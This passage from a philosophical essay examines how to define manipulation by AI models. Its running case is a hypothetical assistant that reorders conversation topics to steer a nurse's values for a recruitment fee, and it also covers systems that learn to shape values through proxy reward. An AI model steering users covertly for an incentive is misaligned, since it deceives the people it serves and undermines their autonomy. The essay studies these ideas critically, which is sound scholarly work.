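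This lets influencers excuse one another. Suppose that without this assistant, the nurse would have used a rival that earns the same fee and also starts with her career. She would have ended up with the same values, so each company could say it made no difference. Harms noticed a related problem. If an AI system did nothing, its owner would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed the owner's values, the original system could match the no-action case by making the same change itself.

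The opposite problem arises when the assistant protects the nurse. Suppose a recruiter would have lied to her until she saw herself as born to work for the agency, but the assistant warns her in time. The warning counts as influence because it changes how her values develop, so the baseline is the values she would have formed because of the lies.

We could also remove the recruiter from the comparison, along with anyone else who would have manipulated her, but we would already need an account of manipulation to know whom to remove. We could not remove everyone either, because a person who had grown up without parents, friends or teachers would hardly have values to compare with the nurse's.

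It can also be unclear what doing nothing would involve. A system that recommends articles has to show people something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and clickbait as the alternative, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For the assistant, inaction might mean refusing to answer one question, staying silent for several weeks, or never having existed. If it had never existed, the agency might have spent the fee on more advertisements.

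Harms suggests comparing a person's values with what they would be if the system had frozen for a moment. That leaves no time for a rival to step in, and it would let the system protect someone who asks for help. But such a short interval makes gradual influence hard to see. At 0.05 a week, the nurse's score changes by less than 0.01 a day, so a daily comparison would show almost no change, even though six weeks of conversation took her from undecided to devoted.

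### When there are several no-influence futures

Without the assistant, the nurse's values might also have depended on chance, such as whether she met that friend at the station. Carroll and colleagues' definition allows for this because it compares probabilities. If she had a 50% chance of putting her career first on her own, and the assistant raised that chance to 95%, the assistant influenced her.

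However, comparing probabilities can miss a lot of influence. Suppose 1,000 nurses look alike to the evaluator, but without an assistant, half would come to put their careers first and half would put home first. If an assistant led every nurse to the opposite priority, the split would still be 50–50, so comparing the two distributions would find no influence. Kanwal and Tran's limits compare only expected preferences, which miss even more. If half the nurses would have ended up at 0.1 on the career scale and half at 0.9, an assistant that left all of them at 0.5 would seem to have had no effect.

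An evaluator with enough information might discover which values some of the nurses would have developed without the assistant, but for others there may be no fact to discover. Many philosophers doubt that there is a fact about whether an untossed coin would have landed heads. Similarly, if a nurse's future without the assistant was undetermined, there may be no fact about which values she would have had. We can then say that the assistant made one outcome more likely, but not that it led her away from the person she would have become.

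Without anyone's influence, she might also have stayed undecided for years. The baseline would then be as indeterminate as her present values, and any friend who helped her make up her mind would move her away from it.

Even if she would certainly have put her career first by March if left alone, it doesn't follow that she already did in January, when the assistant started talking to her about home. A person can be on course to acquire a value she doesn't yet have, and changing that course isn't the same as distorting her values.

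### What a measure of influence is good for

Comparison with the no-influence case can therefore show that an assistant changed people's values, and sometimes by how much, but not whether the change was manipulative. The comparison is still useful because regulators and developers often don't know whether a system has changed people's values at all.

Researchers can sometimes come close to observing a no-influence case. Kanwal and Tran cite a study that randomly assigned people to give up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being than people who stayed on it. Their friends could still use Facebook, so the experiment didn't recreate a world without it, but it is good evidence that the platform was influencing its users. It doesn't show which group's politics were distorted, because the people who stayed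 on Facebook were more polarised but also followed more news.

A measure of influence can also help identify which systems need the closest scrutiny. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence, so a system that people talk to every day for years would face stricter requirements than one they use briefly. This doesn't assume that the more influential system is doing anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues add that developers should be more cautious about a system's influence when inaction is especially hard to define. This seems right for personal assistants, since there may soon be few non-users who are similar to the users.

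For the nurse's complaint, the most useful comparison may be with another assistant rather than with inaction. The operator could randomly assign users to either the usual assistant, which was trained to earn the fee, or an otherwise identical version that wasn't. Suppose that 62% of the first group come to put their careers first, compared with 48% of the second. The 14-percentage-point difference is evidence that the fee is affecting what people come to value. The second group isn't free of influence, and its values needn't be the right ones. But the operator could no longer explain the difference by saying that the assistant had to start somewhere, since that is also true of the version that wasn't trained to earn the fee.

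## Can manipulation be defined by the influencer or the method?

Someone who denies premise 1 can define manipulation by what the influencer thinks or aims at, or by the kind of method used. Either definition might explain how the operator differs from a friend who picks the same order of topics, without relying on any fact about how the nurse ranks career and home.

### Insincerity

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. Robert Noggle's 1996 account covers desires and emotions as well as reasons, but like Mills, he judges them by the influencer's own standards. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes similar conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions prohibit persuaders from appealing to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't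 share.

Suppose a recruiter privately thinks that agency work makes people like the nurse lonely, and that the thrill of running a ward is a poor reason to take it. He talks up the thrill to her anyway. Mills and Noggle can both call this manipulation without knowing how much her career matters to her, because the standard he violates is his own.

The operator in the original example is harder to call manipulative. It thinks the patients are a good reason to move and the friends a good reason to stay, and it has no opinion about which is better. One could say that it gets the nurse to give the patients more attention than it believes they deserve, since Noggle's ideals cover attention too. But the operator may never have considered how much attention they deserve. It chose the more profitable order, and it can't be insincere about what is faulty if it has no view on the matter.

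A retired matron, for example, believes that nursing is a calling and that anyone who puts her home first is wasting a gift. She visits the nurse every day for weeks, describes the patients who will suffer without the nurse, and says that a good nurse ought to feel guilty about staying, as this nurse does. The matron means every word, and used to feel the same guilt about her own weekends off. Because she is sincere, she is only persuading on these accounts. So is a cult recruiter who was converted by the same methods. A company could avoid the charge of manipulation by hiring true believers as recruiters.

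Jason Hanna and others judge faults objectively. On their view, the question is whether the nurse's guilt really is excessive, whatever the matron thinks. But to answer that, we have to know how much the nurse owes her patients compared with her friends, so we need a baseline again.

A better response is to look for a smaller insincerity. The matron may time her visits for the end of night shifts, knowing that tiredness isn't evidence of a vocation. She would then be using a method she thinks is faulty to support a conclusion she believes. This probably covers most real zealots, because people who are desperate to convert someone rarely stick to arguments. It doesn't cover a zealot who sees nothing wrong with the timing. A defender of an insincerity account could say that such a person does wrong without manipulating anyone. Ordinary language may not settle whether this is manipulation, since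 Anne Barnhill thinks we use the word inconsistently on this point.

People can also innocently offer reasons they don't accept themselves. Suppose the nurse is religious, and an atheist friend reminds her that moving would mean leaving the parish she has promised to serve. The friend gives that reason no weight in his own life, but he is being considerate, because he is helping her think about something that matters to her.

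### Carelessness

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that a manipulator need not regard anything as faulty. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some goal and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the target. He compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness" but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan very carefully. However, "carelessness" is less likely to be confused with an adviser's indifference to what people decide, which can be a virtue.

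One of Klenk's examples is a website owner who uses software that tests several page designs and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The winning design may trick customers even though the owner never meant it to. An account based on insincerity fails to count this as manipulation, but the owner wanted sales and didn't care how the page produced them.

The same description fits the assistant's operator, which wants recruits and chose the order because of the fee. It doesn't fit the friend who started with the patients because they came to mind first, since he wasn't trying to get the nurse to choose anything. The matron's case depends on why she uses guilt. She may think it helps the nurse see what she owes her patients. But if she would have switched to flattery as soon as it worked better, she is manipulating the nurse.

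Klenk's account may bring the baseline back because it refers to reasons, as does Gorin's, which requires a deliberate failure to track them. Klenk accepts that we need a fuller description of the ideal that manipulators disregard. As a test, he suggests comparing what the influencer did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons.

The test reveals little about a single conversation with the nurse, because an assistant that aimed only to reveal reasons might also have started with her career. It works better across many conversations. Suppose such an assistant would start with career in about 500 of 1,000 conversations, and the operator's assistant does so in 950. Then something other than the aim of revealing reasons is affecting the order, although we can't tell from the figures which nurses would otherwise have heard about home first.

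To run this test, an evaluator needs a list of reasons but not a ranking of them. Almost everyone would agree that the patients and the friends both belong on the nurse's list. She hasn't settled how they compare, so the test still needs a baseline in her case, but only a weak one. It needs a stronger one for the teenager whose chatbot led him to stop caring about strangers, because the dispute there is over whether their suffering gives him a reason at all.

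Revealing a reason may also involve conveying how strong it is. A doctor who mentions a fatal side effect in the same tone as a mild rash has listed both but has hardly revealed them. If the same is true of career and home, nobody can reveal the nurse's reasons without some view of how they compare, and no fact about her makes any such view correct. Klenk could reply that an adviser can still be accurate by telling her that the comparison is open. That is a good reply, but the assistant would then need to do more than be honest about each consideration. It would have to warn her that she might reach the opposite conclusion if they talked about her home first.

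The most awkward counterexamples to Klenk's account are acts of kindness. Suppose a friend hugs the nurse so that she will stop crying. He has a goal and doesn't choose the hug because it reveals reasons, so the hug fits the account, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Klenk could limit the account to influences on decisions, but a hug can also calm someone enough to decide. Klenk himself notes a related risk that generative AI might be manipulative by definition. The account would then not help distinguish acceptable uses of it from unacceptable ones.

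Mixed motives also cause trouble. Suppose the operator first rejects every script that is unclear or leaves something out. Two scripts remain, one for each order, and the operator uses the one that earns more. It limits itself to these two because it aims to reveal reasons, but it chooses between them based on the fee. If that is enough for manipulation, then the nurse's sister also manipulates her when, knowing that either order would be fair, she starts with home because she would love the nurse to stay nearby. Some people will accept this, but others will think the operator is worse than the sister because people are entitled to expect something different from an adviser than from a relative. In that case, the operator's carelessness is only part of the complaint.

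### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation by a feature of the method. They say manipulation is "hidden influence", which means the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it.

Klenk asks what has to stay hidden: the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the influence. The nurse knows about the fee, so she can guess which outcome the operator wants, and she knows that she is talking to an AI system. She probably doesn't know that the order of topics is changing what she cares about, and in that respect the influence is hidden whatever her values are. The assistant could remedy this by explaining the effect and offering to start again with the topics in reverse order. If she declined, she would have much less reason to complain.

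But explaining an influence doesn't always stop it. Two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we measure them. If a warning were enough, the operator could add one and keep most of its fees. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, the obvious way to fight it is to teach people to spot it, which puts the burden on the targets instead of the manipulators.

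The best-known counterexamples are tactics that people easily notice. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone isn't hiding anything, and victims of guilt trips usually know what is going on. Klenk adds the estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and the subscription that is so tedious to cancel that customers give up. Both tactics work even though buyers and customers can see what is happening.

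Some defenders of this approach say that manipulators must hide their intentions but need not hide their influence. Radim Belohrad claims that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that their methods make their intentions deniable. Neither claim fits the nagging teenager, who would readily admit that he wants a phone.

Whitfield also requires the manipulator to be trying to make the target want or do something other than what he believes her will to be. This condition depends on the influencer's belief about her will rather than on her actual will, which helps when her will is unknown. It helps less with the nurse, because an operator that knows she is undecided believes she has no will on the matter. It isn't clear whether getting her to form one counts as getting her to want something "other".

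### Pressure

Nagging and guilt trips fit better with accounts based on pressure. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

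The recruiter who rings every evening before the nurse has reached any conclusion was a problem for Noggle's Mistake Account. A pressure account avoids this problem because the calls can be manipulative if they make it unpleasant to refuse, whether or not she has made up her mind. We only have to know that she dislikes the calls, and that can be definite even if her ranking of career and home isn't.

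However, the assistant puts no pressure on her. Most of these authors treat pressure as only one form of manipulation, so her case doesn't refute them, but they need another account of it.

Some pressure also seems innocent. The hospital may need an answer by Friday because the ward opens on Monday. Her closest friend may say, truthfully, that he will be heartbroken if she goes. We would probably say the friend differs from the doctor because a patient shouldn't have to take her doctor's moods into account, but may properly consider a friend's feelings. But that is a judgment about which considerations belong in a decision, which goes beyond measuring how much pressure someone is under.

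In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed a narrower condition, on which pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The weakness only has to be supposed, so this condition also depends on the influencer's beliefs. Imagine that the operator's software uses the career-first order only with users it identifies as undecided. The operator is certainly exploiting their indecision. But indecision isn't obviously a weakness, since a nurse who had ranked career above home for no reason would be harder to steer without being any wiser.

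### Injustice

The accounts so far concern manipulative behaviour. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that we need a separate account of *manipulated* behaviour, which starts with the person being influenced. On this account, her behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. He also applies the idea to mental states, so it can cover values.

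Klenk's main example is Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Klenk then varies the story. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. If Iago had been a cyborg, nothing would change for Othello. If Othello had formed the same belief after a bad dream, with no injustice behind it, the story would be tragic, but he wouldn't have been manipulated.

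The variation in which the belief is true matters most for the nurse, because it separates the complaint about how a state of mind came about from any fault in the state itself. Suppose that people who present themselves as advisers owe those they advise a duty not to steer them for money. The operator broke that duty, and the breach explains why the nurse ended up devoted to her career. She has a complaint even though her devotion isn't false, and she would have had the same complaint if the fee had favoured the home-first order.

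This moves the baseline from what she values to what others owe her, which people also disagree about. The operator might argue that it did her no injustice because it disclosed the fee and she accepted the arrangement. But the law already deals with similar disputes about brokers and doctors who have conflicts of interest, and nobody has to discover her true ranking to settle this one. The injustice must be something other than manipulation itself, because a right not to be manipulated would make the account circular. In Othello's case, Klenk points to Iago's negligence about whether Othello saw any real reasons.

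The phrase "in the right way" needs explaining, because an injustice can lead someone to make a choice without anyone manipulating them. A man who buys a new lock because someone burgled his house has not been manipulated into buying it. Similarly, the nurse might take the promotion because her present hospital pays women less than men, which is unjust but not manipulation. One could require that the injustice work by interfering with how the person thinks, but then we have to say which interference counts, as we do with Raz's idea of perverting someone's decisions.

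Other possible counterexamples are cases of manipulation without injustice. A volunteer may agree to let researchers manipulate her in an experiment, and people sulk to get a partner's attention or flirt to make someone desire them. Klenk answers that the injustice needn't be large. This reply works for a partner who sulks unfairly but is less convincing for the volunteer, who consented.

### Systems without clear intentions

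Insincerity requires someone who regards something as faulty. But it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and perhaps nobody at the operator ever thought about the order of topics. In that case, it is hard to identify anyone who was insincere.

Some other accounts adapt more easily. Klenk's carelessness condition can apply to a system's function. If a recommender system offers another video to keep people watching, the offer's function is not to reveal reasons, regardless of what goes on inside the system. The injustice account doesn't require the technology to have any agency.

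*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests instead imputing intention to an AI system based on the aims of its designers or users, the purpose of the product, or its foreseeable effects. Once the operator has seen that career-first conversations produce more recruits, it can foresee that effect, so it can hardly call it an accident. As the paper acknowledges, though, foreseeability is closer to the legal idea of negligence than to intention. Imputation also becomes harder when a system learns to act in ways its designers didn't plan.

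A third group of philosophers relaxes the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pepp and co-authors (2022) hold that machines can manipulate in a looser sense, even if only influencers with intentions can manipulate in the strict sense. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Either approach lets us discuss the nurse's assistant without deciding whether it has a mind. But we still need a test for which influence counts as manipulation in the looser sense, since every assistant that talks to her for weeks will shape her values somehow.

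*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) calls a system manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. (This paper is earlier than the one about Bob and the conspiracy theories.) Each part of the definition has a technical meaning.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. In the nurse's case, the path goes from the order of topics to her values, then to her joining the agency, and then to the reward.

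Intent means that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, has proposed four conditions for it:

1. The system could have acted differently.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

The assistant could have started with home, it learns when a user joins, and its reward goes up when she does. But foresight is hard to establish without looking inside the system. The phrase "as if" means that nobody has to show that the system has a mind. Even a table of responses would qualify if someone had filled it with the outputs of a perfect planner.

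Covertness is how unaware the person is of the specific ways the system is trying to change her. The nurse knows about the fee but probably not about the order, so the assistant is likely to count as manipulative. Applying the definition requires no facts about her values or about whether she is worse off. Carroll and colleagues discuss harm but leave it out of the definition. They say that deciding which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are harmful will be politically fraught in realistic settings.

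Because Carroll and colleagues leave harm out of their definition, it also seems to cover useful teaching software. They mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more. The software has an incentive to change the pupils and would be useless if it ignored that incentive, and few pupils know specifically how it influences them. So in choosing the order, it seems to meet the definition as fully as the nurse's assistant does. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can consent to this kind of influence. But if a pupil's general consent to being taught is enough, the operator can say that the nurse consented to being advised.

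The covertness condition also has trouble with open tactics. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an influence is coercion when the person is aware of it but doesn't assent to it. That would make the recruiter's nightly calls coercive, even though they take away none of the nurse's options. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), use the example of guilt trips to argue that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

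Tarsney instead judges AI-generated content by its effects, and argues that it should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. His view supports an objection to the "as if" definition. Through some quirk of training, a system might lead thousands of people into choices they would reject on reflection, without appearing to plan it. Under the definition, this would not be manipulation, even though the people would be no better off than if the system had planned it. The objection is strong when there is a definite answer to what people would choose on reflection, but for the nurse there isn't one.

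### An adviser who doesn't mind what she decides

If the trouble with the operator is that it wants her to reach a particular result, perhaps a good adviser shouldn't favour any result. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers AI systems that give people relevant information without steering them towards particular desires. People might still change what they want after hearing it, but the system wouldn't have chosen the information to cause that change. This rule needs no baseline. The nurse's assistant would still have to start somewhere, but it wouldn't favour either outcome.

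The rule would be too strict as a definition of manipulation. Parents want their children to turn out kind, and a good friend of the teenager would mind if he stopped caring about strangers. The rule is more plausible for AI advisers, especially if Tarsney is right that they should meet higher standards than people do.

Byrnes finds the proposal attractive but rejects it for the purpose he cares about most. He hopes that future AI systems will discover important and surprising truths, including how to make AI safe, and explain them to us. He doesn't think a system could explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether its listener understood. It would have to notice where she was confused and work out how to correct her. It would then be steering her beliefs and, since beliefs and desires are "entangled", her desires as well.

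He is surely right that good explanation takes this kind of effort. But an adviser that steers someone's beliefs can change her desires without choosing its words for that purpose. Suppose the assistant has two ways of explaining the new ward's shift system. After either one, 90% of nurses can answer questions about it correctly, but 60% of those who hear version A choose the promotion, compared with 40% of those who hear version B. An adviser that cared only about understanding would have no preference between them. If a clearer version of A raised the share of nurses who answer correctly to 95%, the adviser would use it, whether it led more nurses to take the promotion or to stay.

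An auditor could check for this by testing whether the assistant favours explanations that produce recruits over others that people understand equally well. Developers could also try to build in the separation. Carroll and colleagues describe designing a system to ignore an incentive, for example by giving it a model of the world in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of a person's state. They warn that this often makes a system less useful.

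The separation can fail because of how developers measure understanding. Nurses who are keen to move will probably study the shift system more closely and do better on the questions. An assistant trained on their scores could then learn to make nurses keen to move, because that raises the scores. It would be steering their values even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This is the sort of entanglement Byrnes has in mind.

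A reader of Byrnes's essay suggests a compromise in which AI systems would mostly influence beliefs only on questions people had asked for help with, and wouldn't consider what might follow from those beliefs. A system that was worried about the likely outcome could leave a note explaining why, but it shouldn't frame the discussion to change that outcome. The reader admits that this rule might make explanations worse. The advantage for the nurse is that her assistant needn't be indifferent to everything. It could tell her if it thought she was about to ruin her health, as long as it didn't rearrange the conversation to prevent that.

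Caring about whether someone understands is hardest to separate from caring about what she values when the question is what something is worth. An assistant can test whether the nurse understands shift systems, because those questions have right answers, but it can't test in the same way whether she understands what leaving her friends would mean. It might judge that she hasn't really understood what her patients need unless she is moved, and keep explaining until she is. It could sincerely believe, as the matron does, that it was only helping her understand. On questions like these, the safer rule is for the assistant to stop when the nurse says she has heard enough, rather than continue until she reacts as it expects an understanding person to.

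## What if a person's values are only partly indeterminate?

The nurse hasn't settled how her career compares with her home, but she is sure about many other things. She would refuse to wreck her friendships for a slightly better job title or to give up nursing for a few more evenings at home. In some cases, judgments like these may be enough for a baseline. Philosophers who study vague words have a method for drawing definite conclusions from partly indefinite material, and it applies fairly well to values.

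### True on every way of being precise

A man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't help (*Vagueness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Supervaluationism* deals with such cases by considering every acceptable way of making "tall" precise, such as "over 1.78 metres" or "over 1.82 metres". *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) calls a statement "super-true" if it is true on all these precise versions and "super-false" if it is false on all of them. If it is true on some and false on others, it has no truth value.

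Fine explains this gap in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. Making a vague sentence more precise shouldn't change whether it is true. But if a man is borderline tall, we could make "he is tall" precise in ways that make it true or in ways that make it false, so it can't have been either beforehand. A longer sentence can still be true when its parts are neither true nor false. For example, "either he is tall or he isn't" is true wherever we draw the line.

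In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome applies the method to "better than". His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime France between staying with his mother and trying to join the Free French in Britain. Leaving would be better if the journey were easy and he could contribute a lot, while staying would be better if the journey were very dangerous and likely to fail. In cases between these, some ways of making "better" precise favour leaving and others favour staying. Broome argues that hard choices are hard only in this sense.

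Broome is writing about which option is best, but the same logic applies to what the nurse cares about if we replace the precise meanings of a word with *admissible weightings*. These are the ways of weighing her values that the facts about her don't rule out.

### The nurse in numbers

Each of her options gets two scores from 0 to 10, one for career and one for home. If w is the weight on career, an option's total is w × career + (1 − w) × home.

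Her firm judgments limit w. Suppose she is certain that she wouldn't give up seven points of home for three points of career. Then 3w must be less than 7(1 − w), so w is below 0.7. If she is equally certain that she wouldn't give up seven points of career for three of home, w is above 0.3. Nothing about her narrows it further, so we can let w be any value between 0.3 and 0.7.

Staying scores 6 for both career and home. The agency's posts are short and far away, so they score 5 for both. The promotion scores 9 for career and 4 for home. The table also includes the senior post that her own hospital might create, which scores 7 for career and 6 for home.

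| Option (career, home) | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.7 | Compared with staying, which always totals 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | Worse on every weighting |
| Promotion (9, 4) | 5.5 | 7.5 | Worse below w = 0.4, better above it |
| New post at her hospital (7, 6) | 6.3 | 6.7 | Better on every weighting |

Suppose she would have stayed if the assistant had said nothing, but it steers her to the agency instead. The agency is worse than staying on every admissible weighting, so she is worse off by her own values, and we can say so without knowing how she ranks career and home. She therefore still has a baseline for some choices, even though her values are partly indeterminate. Such a loss isn't enough to show manipulation, since an honest adviser could cause one by mistake.

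There is no determinate verdict on steering her to the promotion. Its total is 4 + 5w, which equals 6 when w is 0.4. The promotion is better on three-quarters of the range of w, but this doesn't show that steering her there is probably fine, because the fraction depends on the scale we use. If we instead measure the ratio of career to home, w/(1 − w), the range runs from about 0.43 to 2.33, and the promotion is better above 0.67, which is seven-eighths of the range. Nothing about the nurse makes one scale the right one, so neither fraction is the probability that the promotion is better for her.

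The model also explains why a small raise would leave her as torn as before. If the raise adds 0.2 to both of the promotion's scores, the new offer beats the old one on every weighting, but the new offer still beats staying only when w is above 0.36.

Someone who thinks the nurse's options are on a par can use the same numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and that two are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. The range would then contain the weightings the nurse may rationally adopt. If the promotion and staying are on a par, it is false that staying is better, so the assistant definitely hasn't led her to something worse. If the comparison is vague, it is neither true nor false that staying is better, but an evaluator still couldn't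 prove a loss.

However, judging each step separately can miss a loss. Suppose the nurse has accepted the promotion and the assistant talks her into staying in her current job instead. A month later it talks her into a version of the promotion on a worse ward, which scores 8.5 for career and 3.5 for home. Neither step has a determinate verdict, because staying beats each version of the promotion on some weightings and loses on others. But she ends up with a job that is half a point worse on every weighting than the promotion she first accepted. An assistant that talks to someone for years could do this many times, so an evaluator should compare the beginning with the end as well as checking each conversation.

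### How far does the range extend?

Varzi acknowledges that it is notoriously difficult to say what makes a way of being precise admissible. The nurse's firm refusals give a partial answer, but her certainty probably fades gradually. She may be sure that 0.8 gives her career too much weight, fairly sure about 0.72 and unsure about 0.69. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning.

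This matters for options near the edge. Suppose a post overseas scores 8 for career and 1 for home. At w = 0.7 it totals 5.9, so steering her there is a loss on every weighting in the range. At 0.72 it totals 6.04, so if we admit that weighting, steering her there is no longer a loss on every weighting. The agency, however, is worse for both career and home, so it loses at any w from 0 to 1. A regulator would be safest focusing on cases like that, where the influence leaves someone worse off in every respect she cares about.

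Supervaluationism also has the awkward consequence that "there is an exact weight the nurse gives her career" is true, because every admissible weighting includes one, even though no particular number is that weight. The encyclopedia raises the equivalent worry about the exact day on which a child stops being a child. Supervaluationists say there is such a day, then add that they don't really mean it. In the nurse's case, the danger is that someone takes the sentence literally and looks for the number. I don't think this undermines the verdict on the agency, which depends only on the weightings agreeing.

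### When the conversation narrows the range

So far the assistant has influenced her choice without changing the range of w. In the original example, the conversation changed her values. Suppose the career-first version narrows w to between 0.5 and 0.7. The promotion then totals between 6.5 and 7.5, more than staying at every remaining weighting. The home-first version might narrow w to between 0.3 and 0.38, where the promotion totals at most 5.9, less than staying.

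If we judge each conversation by the range it produced, both benefited her. If we use the range she started with, both verdicts are indeterminate. The method for handling vagueness doesn't determine which range to use, because it is designed for words like "tall", whose meanings don't usually change while we are applying them.

Fine's condition that a sharpening must preserve what was already true suggests a rule that an influence may settle open questions as long as it doesn't overturn settled ones. Both conversations meet this condition, because everything that held on all weightings from 0.3 to 0.7 still holds on a smaller part of that range. If the assistant had pushed the nurse to between 0.75 and 0.85, the overseas post would have started to look better than staying, a ranking she had firmly rejected. The rule explains why Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories seems worse than what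 happened to the nurse, since it overturned a definite view.

As a complete account, though, the rule is too lenient, because it lets the operator keep whichever part of the range earns the fee. It is also too strict. A woman who has always put work before everything may change her mind after a long talk with a dying colleague, and few people would say that he distorted her values. We could count some overturned judgments as improvements, but then we would need another way to recognise an improvement.

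### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids choosing between the earlier and the later values by consulting all of them. They call an AI system's policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the total score expected by someone in state of mind θ, π is again the system's policy, and π₀ is inaction. If several policies pass, the system should pick one that no other passing policy beats under one reward function without doing worse under another.

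The test is attractive because it still lets a system influence people. Tutors and therapy chatbots are useful largely because they do this, and the test permits their influence when every possible self would welcome it or at least not mind it. Carroll and colleagues compare the test with seven other objectives, including satisfying the person's initial, current or final preferences. All seven can produce a policy that at least one possible self would judge worse than inaction.

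If we count only the weightings from 0.3 to 0.7, the test gives sensible results for the nurse. The assistant may steer her to the new post at her own hospital but not to the agency. It may not steer her to the promotion either, since staying is better when w is below 0.4. Steering her to the promotion wouldn't necessarily be manipulative, though. The test forbids steering in mixed cases as a precaution, but a definition of manipulation needn't include all steering toward options that aren't clear improvements.

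But the test isn't limited to 0.3 and 0.7, because it counts every state of mind the system could bring about under some policy. Suppose that with several months of effort, the assistant could make the nurse dislike being in charge, so that a better career counted slightly against an option. At w = −0.1, the new post totals 5.9 and staying totals 6. Steering her to the new post therefore fails the test, even if the assistant would never try to change her that way.

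A more persuasive assistant can produce more states of mind, so the test permits it to do less. If it could make someone hate anything, the test would rule out almost every action. Inaction always passes, because the test compares it only with itself. Bob's original self vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories, but his converted self can't veto leaving him alone, however much he would dislike it. The test gives the answer most people want for Bob, but it also forbids the personal trainer from nudging Diana off the couch.

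Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will often be the only policy that passes. They suggest that where no action is unambiguously good, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a system that feeds people conspiracy theories, but less so for one that tells a nurse about a vacancy, when the objection comes from a version of her who will probably never exist.

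The obvious repair, ignoring values that only the influence could produce, would also exclude values that the influence is meant to produce. A man who signs up for lessons in a kind of music he can't yet enjoy gives up evenings he values now for a pleasure he will value only if the lessons work. By his present values, the lessons may simply be a loss. To count his future love of music but not the nurse's future dislike of responsibility, we have to say which ways of acquiring a value are acceptable.

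### Her standards for being influenced

The nurse may have definite views about how others should influence her, even though she is undecided about her career. She might be sure that nobody should choose what she hears first because an employer is paying for it, but not mind a friend starting wherever he likes. These *standards for being influenced* could supply a baseline of her own without ranking career against home. If the operator chose what she heard first because an employer paid for it, the operator would have influenced her in a way she rejects, whichever job she took.

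The mathematical model that Carroll and colleagues use can't express such standards directly, because it lets a person score what happens to her but not changes in her values. They suggest that letting people score these changes too might better capture personal autonomy and whether influence is legitimate.

One way to use her standards is to ask for consent in advance. In the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a reader argues that influence people have consented to becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another replies that plenty of people consent to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist. In the second reader's view, people who consent are predicting that their future selves will find the changes beneficial, based on an estimate of the adviser's character and ability, and their consent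 doesn't cover whatever the adviser then decides to do.

The reply seems right to me, and it shows why the nurse's agreement to use the assistant settles so little. She knew about the fee and agreed to receive advice, but nobody asked her whether the fee could determine the order of topics. More specific consent would carry more weight. For example, she could agree to let the assistant choose where to start, as long as it ignores who is paying and goes through the topics again in the other order before she decides.

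The operator could still shape her answer by asking after three weeks of conversation, when she has come to trust the assistant. So the request for consent should come before the influence it covers, preferably from someone who doesn't earn the fee. Even then, a person can consent without understanding what she is agreeing to, for example if she has never noticed that the order of topics affects her.

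### Following the user's own idea of manipulation

Another reader of the essay proposes that users tell a very capable AI system not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so that the users can decide. In the reader's example, a system that likes pink ponies tells the user that it plans to present possible futures in ways that make ponies look good, and that it expects the user to end up agreeing. The user can accept this or tell it to stop. The nurse's assistant could similarly disclose how starting with her career might influence her, and she could tell it to start somewhere else.

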